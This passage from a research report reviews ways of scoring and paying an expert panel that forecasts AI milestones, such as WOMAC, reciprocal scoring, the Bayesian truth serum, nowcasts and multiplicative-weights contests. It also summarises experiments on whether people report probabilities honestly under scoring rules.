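In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) worked out how many independent events different contests need to pick a near-best forecaster. A forecaster is near-best if the average squared difference between their beliefs and the true probabilities is within some tolerance, ε, of the best forecaster's.

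They studied the version of ELF with a lottery for each question, and an alternative based on *multiplicative weights*, a method from online learning (machine learning in which an algorithm learns as outcomes arrive). The alternative also draws the winner at random, but makes each panelist's chance proportional to exp(η × her total score), where the organisers choose η. A larger η favours high scorers more strongly. If η is below 1/4, a panelist with a sensible strategy never reports a probability more than 4η from her belief, so a smaller η keeps reports closer to panelists' beliefs.

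The table applies their formulas to LEAP's 339 experts, with a tolerance of 0.1. The middle column leaves out constants, so it shows only how the requirement grows with panel size, n. The last column includes the published constants, and meeting its requirement guarantees a near-best winner at least 90% of the time.

| Contest | Events, constants left out | Events, constants included |
|---|---|---|
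| Best score wins, if everyone is honest | log n ÷ ε² ≈ 580 | 1,600 |
| Multiplicative weights | log n ÷ ε² ≈ 580 | 176,000 |
| Lottery on each question | n log n ÷ ε² ≈ 200,000 | 1.6 million |

At LEAP's planned pace of 60 to 72 questions a year, 580 events would take eight to ten years and 200,000 would take about 3,000, even if every question resolved. These event counts are large enough to cover the worst case, and a contest may often pick a good winner with far fewer. But a tolerance of 0.1 is generous. If the best forecaster were perfect, someone whose probabilities were off by 30 points on every question would still count as near-best. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01, which corresponds to errors of about 10 points, would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

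Holding a lottery on each question works badly even when one panelist is clearly the best. Suppose she gives 100% to 72 events that all happen, while the other 338 panelists give them 0%. She has a 2-in-339 chance of winning each lottery, so there is a 65% chance that she wins none and the prize goes to someone who was wrong about every event.

Multiplicative weights has a similar problem when questions are few. The guarantee in the table requires an η of 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of beliefs. But after 72 questions, a panelist with a perfect total would be only about 20% more likely to win than one with the worst possible total. Raising η would improve her chances, but the guarantee would then allow larger gaps between reports and beliefs.

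### Scoring against the best forecasters instead of the outcome

Much of the difficulty comes from scoring probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, an expert who sensibly forecast 6% gets a very poor score. *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"; Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring forecasters against an estimate of the true probability instead.

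To score a panelist on one question, WOMAC sets aside her forecasts and that question's outcome. It finds the combination of her peers' forecasts that best fits the remaining outcomes, then applies that combination to the question being scored. Her score is the squared difference between her forecast and this combined forecast. In the example above, if the combined forecast were 4%, her 6% would score 0.0004 instead of 0.88.

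Contests often have more forecasters than questions, which makes it hard to learn a separate weight for each person. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a simple average of the most accurate peers' forecasts. In their data, using about the top 5% worked best, though the exact share made little difference.

They tested the method on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters who had all answered 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly picked between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on those, and checked which scores better predicted accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted it better than ordinary squared error in both contests. In the larger contest, using only 100 of the forecasters instead of all of them made little difference. This is encouraging for a panel of LEAP's size, although the ten test questions came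 from the same contest as the others and resolved much sooner than long-range AI forecasts do.

The case that WOMAC encourages honest forecasts is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium (each forecaster does best by being honest if the others are) when organisers score forecasts against the true probabilities. The proof assumes that questions are independent, that forecasters' errors are unrelated given the truth, and that their beliefs have a certain symmetry. But nobody knows the true probabilities, and there is no such proof for scoring against WOMAC's estimate. Data from past contests can't show whether WOMAC encourages honesty either, because the forecasters were not competing under it.

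Panelists might try to guess what their best peers will say, though Srinivasan and colleagues think this unlikely because outcomes determine who those peers are. With few outcomes, however, the wrong people could be chosen as the best peers. In a panel of 339, the top 5% of a panelist's peers would be 17 people. If one breakthrough had settled most of the year's questions, those 17 could be the most bullish panelists, and everyone else's score would depend on how closely they agreed with them. The proposed remedy for related questions is to fit a separate model to each group, but dividing 30 outcomes among several groups would leave each model very little data.

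WOMAC can also penalize an expert for knowing more than her peers. Suppose she has good reason to report 90% when the most accurate peers average 40%, and the event happens. Her Brier score is 0.01, but her WOMAC score is 0.25 (lower is better for both). Panels recruit experts partly for knowledge that others lack, so this would be a serious drawback in a prize scheme. WOMAC seems more useful as a second measure of forecasting skill that panelists need not consider when they answer.

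### Choosing a scheme

Organisers can avoid a contest by paying panelists in proportion to their scores. Kilgour and Gerchak's method makes the budget predictable by paying each panelist according to how her score compares with the others' average. For example, each panelist could receive $10 per question, plus $10 times her quadratic score minus the others' average score, with the subtraction done first. She would get between $0 and $20, and the total for 339 people would always be $3,390 per question, or about $102,000 for 30 questions. But misreporting her probability by ten percentage points would cost her only ten cents on average, which is too little to encourage careful research.

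Drawing a $3,390 prize by ELF on each question replaces 339 transfers with one and leaves each panelist's expected payment unchanged. Like the binarized scoring rule, it gives cautious panelists no reason to distort their reports. Unlike I-ELF, separate prizes don't rely on independent beliefs, provided that winning one doesn't change how much a panelist wants another. However, the winner will often be someone who forecast badly. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or the online-learning alternative, and suggest that organisers dislike the randomness.

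A small prize for the best score on each question is the worst arrangement for honesty, because every prize depends on a single outcome. If a sponsor insists on rewarding the best score, one prize for a whole year's questions would do less harm than 30 separate ones, even though many small prizes sound fairer.

Paying panelists a flat fee, regardless of accuracy, gives them no financial reason to exaggerate, though some may put in less effort. It won't remove competition if the organisers publish a ranking, because experts may care more about coming first than about a few hundred dollars.

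For a panel with about 30 outcomes a year, flat pay and private scores are probably the best starting point. If there is money to reward accuracy, the organisers could add an ELF prize for each question and explain to panelists that winning depends more on luck than on skill.

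## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes will not be known in time

A prize for accuracy does little to encourage careful forecasts about 2040, because someone who discounts future money at 10% a year would value $100 paid then at about $26 today. Forecasts of disasters have a worse problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt. If the firm can pay her only when it survives, she does best to report zero, whatever she believes. The same goes for a panelist who could collect her prize only if a global catastrophe didn't happen.

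*Intersubjective scoring* avoids the wait by comparing a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Organisers can often do this as soon as everyone has answered. But a panelist's best answer then depends on what the others say, so honesty is at most an equilibrium, meaning it is the best strategy if the others are honest too. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. Lehmann therefore advises against intersubjective methods when the outcome will be available.

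### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that don't communicate. The organisers pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median.

Paying forecasters only when their answers match does not by itself give them a reason to be accurate. Suppose three forecasters paid this way estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. Agreeing on any one of these answers is an equilibrium. To rule out the first two, Karger, Monrad and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always does the modelling, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the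 same answer. The other forecasters then have to do the modelling too in order to match that answer.

The last assumption is doubtful for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of joint work on AI risk hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Suppose a panelist has studied a milestone and believes it has a 40% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 12%. If she reports 40%, she expects a penalty of (0.40 − 0.12)², or 0.078. If she reports 12%, she expects no penalty, so that is her best report, and the organisers never learn that she believes 40%. If she sees a 25% chance that the other group's median will be 40%, her best report rises to only 19% (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 12%).

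Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters who know the other team has an excellent record have little reason to expect it to be biased. They also argue that information rarely stays private in a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it must also persuade enough of the team to move its median. And this second argument doesn't apply if the two groups have read the same evidence and judged it differently.

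Shared information can also lead all panelists to report dates they don't believe. Suppose they have all seen a published forecast of 2040 for some milestone, and one panelist's own research points to 2030. She trusts the two equally, so she believes 2035. She expects her colleagues' research to point to 2035 on average, and if they also average their findings with the published date, they will report about 2037 or 2038. She should therefore report that too. But if they all reason this way, their reports move closer to 2040, and so should hers. The only stable result is that everyone reports 2040, whatever their own research suggests.

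In the formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters share no information at the start, so they have no published figure to drift towards. They also care somewhat about the truth for its own sake, which would limit such drift but not prevent it. LEAP publishes the results of each wave, so its panelists would have many figures to match.

### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

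- The Brier group heard that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each.
- The reciprocal group heard that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.
- The control group heard that five winners would be drawn at random.

The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

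| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, the reciprocal group was clearly more accurate than the control group and statistically indistinguishable from the Brier group. On the second, it was slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. The second measure sums the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, which favours narrow ranges, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in skill. The reciprocal group also put in about as much effort as the others, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the Brier group and 37 for the control group.

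This is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict a respected group's forecasts. It's weaker evidence that two teams of equals would do the same for each other. As Lehmann points out, the participants may have assumed that superforecasters knew far more than the participants themselves did. If so, their best guess at the truth was also their best guess at the superforecasters' forecasts. An AI expert matched with other experts, or with superforecasters she thinks are too sceptical, would not assume that the other group knew far more than she did.

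The second study used the method as intended. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how 13 policies, two of which combined measures, would change the totals. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so the forecasters' bonuses depended on the other team's median forecasts.

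The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single measure, although several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Forecasters can also agree because they rely on the same source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) notes that forecasters could match a leading paper on the subject by finding it and reporting its results.

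The total number of deaths did become known. The forecasters' pooled median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. They made these forecasts before anyone had approved a vaccine or identified the later variants, so large errors are understandable, but reciprocal scoring would have given the forecasts good scores despite those errors.

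After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average, even though the group had been selected for its record and briefed on the method.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring always favours the answer that the panelist expects to be typical. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, can favour a minority answer. Organisers ask each panelist for her own answer and for the share of the panel that she thinks will give each answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

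ln(x_k ÷ g_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(y_j ÷ x_j).

Here x_k is the share of the panel that gave answer k, and g_k is the geometric mean of the panelists' predictions of that share. The second part is a sum over all possible answers j, where y_j is her prediction of the share that gave answer j. This part is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The organisers choose α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

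Suppose a yes-or-no question asks whether AI will reach some milestone by 2040. If 40% of the panel answers "yes" and the predicted share of "yes" answers was 25%, "yes" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 and "no" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. "Yes" is the less common answer, but it scores better because it was more common than predicted.

Honesty can pay because a panelist's own opinion tells her something about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that a new argument for early AGI will convince either 40% or 10% of the panel, with equal chances. A panelist who finds it convincing should now think that the 40% case is four times as likely as the other, and expect 34% of the panel to say "yes". One who finds it unconvincing should expect only 22%. If everyone else answers honestly, the first part of the score is as follows:

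| Share of panel convinced | "Yes" earns | "No" earns |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

The convinced panelist expects a score of 0.17 for answering "yes" and −0.12 for "no". The unconvinced panelist expects −0.33 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no", so each expects to score higher by answering truthfully.

This works only if panelists share the same starting beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same experience. If the convinced panelist thinks her colleagues are stubborn and expects only 10% of them to say "yes", she would expect to score best by answering "no". Lehmann reports that in published datasets, people often have very different starting beliefs about the question. Dishonest equilibria also exist in which panelists score at least as well as they would by being honest.

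The truth serum also requires a large panel and a fixed list of answers, so organisers have to sort numerical forecasts into ranges. Lehmann describes a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that did this for experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, earned high positive scores. Those who forecast a rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative score, even though no outcome could make their forecast less accurate than both of the others.

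### Choice matching

Cvitanić and colleagues designed *choice matching* in 2019 as a more intuitive alternative. Organisers ask a multiple-choice question whose answer nobody can check, along with a second question that can be scored. A panelist's total is a weighted average of her own score on the second question and the average score on it of the other panelists who chose the same answer as her to the first. She should therefore choose the answer given by people whose forecasts on the second question she trusts.

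Suppose the first question asks whether AGI will exist by 2040, and the second asks for the probability that AI will pass a certain benchmark by the end of next year. Everyone who answers "yes" to the first question gives the benchmark a 65% chance, and everyone who answers "no" gives it 25%. A panelist who expects AGI by 2040 and gives the benchmark a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 for the "yes" group and 0.41 for the "no" group. She therefore does best by answering "yes".

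But someone who expects AGI by 2040 may give the benchmark only a 30% chance. She would want to be scored with the "no" group, so she would do best to answer "no" on AGI, falsely. And if both groups gave the benchmark the same probability, nobody would have a financial reason to answer the AGI question truthfully.

A second question that avoids this problem is hard to find. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired how much people would pay for solar panels with how much they would spend on planting trees. Only 54% of participants thought that people willing to pay more for one would also spend more on the other, and 25% thought they would spend less. Forecasting AI poses a similar problem, because people who disagree about the long run often make similar forecasts for next year.

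The second question can instead ask forecasters to predict how the panel will answer the first. This removes the need to wait or to find a related milestone, but the score then does not depend on what happens in the world.

### Asking the panel again later

Organisers can also score a forecast against the panel's later view. At the resolution date, they can ask the panel for a *nowcast*, an estimate of how things stand then. If the question is still years from resolving, they can use the panel's updated forecast.

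The panelist in the earlier example believes 40% when the others say 12%. If the organisers will score her against a nowcast made in 2040, and she expects the panel to recognise the milestone if it has been reached, she can safely report 40%. If they will score her against the panel's 2028 forecast, her best report depends on how far she expects the others to move by then. If she expects them to move halfway to her view on average, she should report 26%. A longer wait reduces the pressure to conform but delays feedback.

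If a panelist agrees with her colleagues, scoring her against their later forecast doesn't distort her report, provided they respond sensibly to news. Suppose they all say 30% today. News may raise or lower their forecast, but the expected rises and falls cancel out, so her best prediction of their later forecast is 30%. If their forecast tends to follow fashion, she scores best by predicting where fashion will move it, which may differ from what she believes about the milestone.

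Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of prediction markets for questions many decades away. The last market, in 2095, would predict the outcome in 2100. The 2090 market would predict the 2095 price, and so on back to the present, so that nobody has to wait more than about five years to be paid. A panel could do the same by having each wave predict the next wave's forecast. But only the last group in the chain is scored against the outcome, so an error could persist for decades if every group expects the next to share it.

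LEAP uses the nowcast for questions that no outside source can settle, such as its "General AI Progress" question. Among LEAP's first 18 questions, titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) counts two others that ask what percentage of the panel will say something. LEAP scores most of its other forecasts against outcomes.

A forecast of a future panel vote depends on what the forecaster expects of both AI and the panel. Panelists can also vote in 2030 for the result they predicted in 2025. One vote among 339 hardly matters, but a large group with the same forecast could tilt the result without coordinating.

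### What researchers have tested

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He found few experiments and mostly weak evidence, and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend using these methods in science, policy or business.

In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers told participants that they would earn more by being truthful, without explaining the method. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it makes answers slightly but consistently more accurate. In one experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the money was real, and 81% said they would when it was hypothetical. Among students told that honesty would pay, the hypothetical figure fell to 66%. But a warning about the usual bias, which needed no scoring formula, worked just as well.

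Telling AI experts that honesty maximises their pay would be risky, because many of them could look up the formula and find that this is true only under assumptions their panel doesn't meet.

Participants who understand a scoring method may exploit it. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple game many times and were paid according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The simple, repeated game made this easy. A panel that answers a few times a year would find it harder to coordinate, although its members often know one another.

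Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) explained the payments in full and found a more encouraging result. Participants had to guess which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do an unpaid task to get a clue. Those paid according to other people's answers did more of these tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those paid for guessing correctly. So payments based on other people's answers can encourage people to look for information. This matters more for an AI panel than preventing lies, because most experts have little reason to lie about their forecasts but may not have much time to research them.

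Lehmann argues that methods should be judged against just asking people what they think. The randomized study of reciprocal scoring is one of the few to show better forecasts by that comparison. Ezra Karger, one of the inventors of reciprocal scoring, now works on LEAP, whose panel would be a good place to repeat the experiment. Organisers could randomly assign panelists to flat pay, ordinary scoring or reciprocal scoring for one wave of near-term questions, then compare their accuracy a year later.

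### Spotting skilled forecasters early

Organisers can measure forecasters' skill using other people's forecasts, without paying for those forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) had people forecast the same events at the same times and scored each person by how close their forecasts were to their peers'. These scores were available immediately, before the outcomes were known, and were valid and reliable measures of forecasting talent. Small groups chosen this way, and sometimes single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds.

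Agreeing with the crowd is a sign of skill if people's errors are mostly independent, because the average is then close to the best available forecast, and someone who is usually near it probably makes small errors. As with WOMAC, an average can even be a better standard for scoring forecasts than the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. When the event happens, which is 30% of the time, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score. Comparing them with the group's average ranks them correctly as long as that average is below 40%.

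*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* supports this with a simulation and a study of 894 people. Scores based on other people's forecasts measured ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. A panel with 30 resolved questions a year could benefit a great deal, since it could learn something about its members' ability from every question, including those about 2040.

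Organisers can combine the two kinds of score. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) score resolved questions against outcomes and open questions against the group's combined forecast. In data from two past tournaments, this mixture predicted forecasters' final scores better than their record on resolved questions alone did, though the advantage shrank as more questions resolved. On their own, the scores on open questions predicted later accuracy very well in one tournament but barely in the other. Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't explain the difference.

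All of this research used questions that resolved soon enough to check the method. Closeness to the crowd's forecast could mean something different on a question about AGI in 2050, where it may identify people who have weighed the arguments well or people who have simply read the last survey.

If panelists knew that closeness to their peers would earn them money or status, they would have the same reason to conform as under reciprocal scoring. Himmelstein and colleagues found that organisers can instead ask for *metapredictions*, which are forecasts of what others will say. These are scored against the others' actual answers, so panelists do best by reporting them honestly. The panelist who believes the probability is 40% can say so and separately predict that the others will say 12%.

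### When everyone makes the same mistake

Methods that score forecasts against other people's answers can't detect an error that everyone shares. If a milestone really has a 40% chance and the rest of the panel says 12%, a dissenter who says 40% is penalised 0.078 under reciprocal scoring. If the organisers scored against the outcome, her expected score would be better than the others' by the same amount. Agreement is therefore no guide to accuracy unless the panelists have different sources of error, and AI panels have sometimes erred together, as LEAP's low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro suggest.

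In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give the example of asking people which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert paid to match the others should say Florida, even though she knows it is wrong.

The problem can also discourage people from becoming experts. In another of their examples, students grade one another's essays. Two students who check only the grammar of a well-written essay each have a 90% chance of a favourable impression, and they agree 82% of the time. Two who carefully judge the quality of a good essay each have a 70% chance of recognising it, and they agree only 58% of the time. Students paid for agreement would therefore earn more by checking the grammar. Panelists forecasting AI milestones might similarly extend a trend line or copy the last published median.

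Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for the harder judgment, on the assumption that experts know what less informed people will say. For example, someone who knows that the answer is Maine probably also knows that others will guess Florida, so she can report both. This assumption holds less clearly for AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others would be.

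Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting outcomes, calling outcomes the gold standard and intersubjective scores a "silver standard". They consider intersubjective scores worth trusting only if they show some benefit, such as reducing random swings in the estimates, correcting a systematic bias, or predicting outcomes that organisers can check. Their main protection against shared error is to choose a reference group whose members everyone knows were accurate on questions that did resolve.

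This defence works if skill on resolved questions carries over to the distant ones, and if the group's members don't all rely on the same mistaken assumption. A good record on elections and oil prices shows that forecasters are careful and well calibrated. It is much weaker evidence of whether they are right to expect AI progress to continue at its recent pace, because a single belief about that pace can affect every forecast they make for 2040.

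Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose *shadowing*, which pairs every question that will take years to resolve with a second one about the other team's median forecast. Panelists get feedback within days, though only on how well they understand the other team, not AI. For an AI panel, the two questions are probably best kept separate. Organisers could ask each panelist for her own forecast without paying for accuracy, then offer a small prize for predicting the other team's median. The panelist who believes 40% would have no reason to hide it, and the organisers would learn whether she knows how unusual her view is.

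Organisers should also ask panelists to predict the other group's forecasts on some questions that resolve within a year. If the panelists who do this best also turn out to be the most accurate about AI, there is more reason to trust the scores on distant questions. This check would take several years, because there would be perhaps 30 outcomes a year and many of them would be related. Even if a panel did well while progress followed its recent trend, its members could all be wrong about when the trend will break.

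## Whether panelists learn to report well from few rounds

Under a proper scoring rule, a panelist who shades or exaggerates her forecasts will score worse in the long run, so in principle she could learn from her scores to stop. At 30 outcomes a year, that could take most of a decade, and she may well draw the wrong conclusion from her scores before then.

### How many outcomes honesty needs

Suppose a panelist believes that each of many events is 80% likely, and wonders whether to report 80% or 70%. Under the Brier score, honesty saves her 0.05 when the event happens (0.04 instead of 0.09) and costs her 0.15 when it doesn't (0.64 instead of 0.49). On average she gains

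0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question.

The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the gain has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08. Over n independent questions, her average gain has a standard error of 0.08 ÷ √n. The true gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n = 256. With that many questions, she has only a 50% chance of seeing an average gain at least two standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance, she would need about 520 questions.

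LEAP planned to ask 60 to 72 questions a year, so a panelist would need about four years to see 256 outcomes if every question resolved promptly. At 30 outcomes a year, it would take eight and a half years, and the panel is only certain to run for three. If outcomes come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, she needs about 560 outcomes instead of 256, which makes the wait longer.

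A panelist can detect a large mistake from far fewer questions than a small one. If she believes p and her report is off by d, she needs 16p(1 − p) ÷ d² questions. Someone who believes 80% but always answers 50% could detect the mistake from about 28 outcomes, while a five-point error at the same belief takes more than a thousand.

These figures assume that she rescores every question under both reports. If she instead reported 80% on some questions and 70% on others, then compared her average scores, she would need about 3,300 questions in each set, because the outcomes of the two sets would also differ by chance.

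A panelist who follows the algebra doesn't need any outcomes to see that honest reporting gives the best expected score. The others can rely only on their results and the organisers' word, and people don't usually wait for 256 results before changing what they do.

### An experiment with known odds

To test whether incentives make people honest, a researcher needs to know what those people believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, dealt with this by telling participants the odds. They showed 299 University of Pittsburgh students two urns, each holding five red or blue balls, with more red balls in the red urn than in the blue one. They picked one urn at random and told participants the chance that it was the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants then reported how likely it was that the urn was red.

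The screen showed the right answer to this first question. Participants next saw a ball drawn from the chosen urn and gave a new probability, then saw another draw and gave a third. They did this for ten periods, with new urns or odds each time.

The researchers paid through the binarized scoring rule, which converts a Brier score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8. They told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. What differed between the five groups of about 60 was how much else they learned about the payments:

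- The *Information* group read a description of the rule and saw, as they moved a slider, the chance of winning that each report would give them for either urn. After each period, they also saw the chances they had earned.
- The *Calculator* group had all this plus a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance of winning.
- The *Description* group read how the rule worked but saw no numbers.
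- The *No Information* group knew only that accuracy was best and that the prize was $8.
- The *Feedback* group began like the No Information group, but saw the chances they had earned after each period.

Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed at all from the stated odds:

| Group | All first guesses | Odds of 50% | Other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
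| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback, periods 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, periods 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Participants who saw the payoffs in numbers gave more false reports than those who didn't, although the rate was lower with the calculator than without it. In the Information group, 85% gave a false report at least once, compared with half of the No Information group. The average false report in the Information group was 17 points away from the stated odds, so these were not misclicks. Practice didn't reduce the group's rate of false reports, which showed no trend over the ten periods.

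When the stated odds were not 50%, about 54% of the Information group's false reports lay between those odds and 50%, and 33% lay towards the nearer extreme. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The No Information group's false reports did not tend towards 50%.

The payoffs help explain the attraction of reporting closer to 50%. A participant who reports 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Losing five points if the urn is red to gain 15 if it is blue looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. One participant stayed at 50% because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways", but at odds of four to one an honest report would have given an 84% chance.

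Risk aversion does not seem to have caused the misreporting. The binarized rule is designed to make it irrelevant, and participants' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. In another test, 162 participants chose among the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs or forecasts. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and they again leaned towards the centre.

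LEAP scores probabilities by the ordinary Brier score instead. Danz and colleagues also tested a version of this rule online, with 60 people in each group. They found that 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the payoffs and 25.6% when they didn't.

### What ten rounds of results taught

The Feedback group most resembles panelists who receive their scores after each wave. Its members were at first as truthful as those who knew nothing about the payoffs, but within four periods their rate of false reports rose to match the Information group's. By then, each member had seen the results of a dozen guesses, far too few to tell whether truthful reports increased their payoffs.

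Danz and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a pull to the centre, but in their breakdown more reports moved towards the nearer extreme. For odds other than 50%, reports that moved towards the centre rose from 3.1% of answers in the first two periods to 8.7% in the last two, while those that moved towards the nearer extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%. The numbers are small, with the 8.7% and 27.5% representing about six and 19 reports. But it appears that people who learn the payoffs from results may exaggerate, while those who see the payoffs in advance tend to shade their reports towards the centre.

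Results could mislead panelists because an honest forecast of 80% never looks best after a single outcome. If the event happens, as it usually will, a higher forecast would have scored better, and if it doesn't, a lower one would have. Organisers who send panelists a score for each question as it resolves would mislead them in the same way.

Misreporting can also hide real differences between groups. In a separate experiment, Danz and colleagues had 142 students compete at adding numbers and then estimate their chance of having come first. When participants didn't see the payoffs, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the payoffs, the gap was four points and no longer statistically significant, mainly because men's answers were closer to the centre. A panel whose experts hold stronger views than its superforecasters could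 likewise appear to disagree less than it does.

### How well the finding holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull to the centre by reanalysing the original data. Their work makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but they recruited no new participants, so it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way.

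Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then reviewed the many ways researchers have tested incentives for honesty. Some tests examine how people answer under a payment scheme, and others whether they choose its supposedly best option when they see the bare payoffs. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. The review covers more than one laboratory, but its evidence isn't wholly new. *Data and Code for: Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* lists four earlier papers, including the 2022 study, as the sources of its data.

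The main evidence against panelists learning to report well from few rounds comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, a set of slides by Healy and Kagel, two economists at Ohio State University. In their experiment, people answered questions alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on an answer through a chat window, so the researchers could read what they believed and whether they were trying to game the elicitation mechanism.

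One question showed a jar from which the chance of drawing red was 60%. Among individuals paid by the binarized rule, with the payoffs on screen, 96.6% answered correctly, and so did every pair. When a coin flip made the right answer 50%, 84.8% of individuals and 93.1% of pairs were correct. People who saw no payoff details did about as well, but not reliably better. On harder questions, which required averaging or updating on evidence, most errors seemed to come from confusion.

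Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, under which anyone who believes 60% should report 100%, and gave participants no advice about the best answer. About 90% of individuals and all of the pairs still reported 60% for the jar. On another question, one pair agreed that the answer was 60, noticed that 100 gave them a better chance of the prize, and entered 100. But most people told the truth even when it lowered their chance of the prize, perhaps because they dislike lying or pay little attention to the formula.

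The two sets of results may differ because the screens looked different. Participants in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider, and the payoffs beneath it changed as they moved along it, while those in Ohio typed a number. Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider produced inexact answers and that the changing payoffs distracted people from the odds, which appeared in small type. They repeated part of the comparison online with about 100 people in each of five groups, but with different pictures, instructions and participants. They call this a "robust replication" and ask people not to say that the Pittsburgh result failed to replicate.

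In both sets of experiments, telling people that honesty is best and leaving the payoffs off the answer screen does no harm. The two teams still disagree about whether displaying the payoffs does much damage, but an organiser can leave them out without settling that question.

### From students to AI experts

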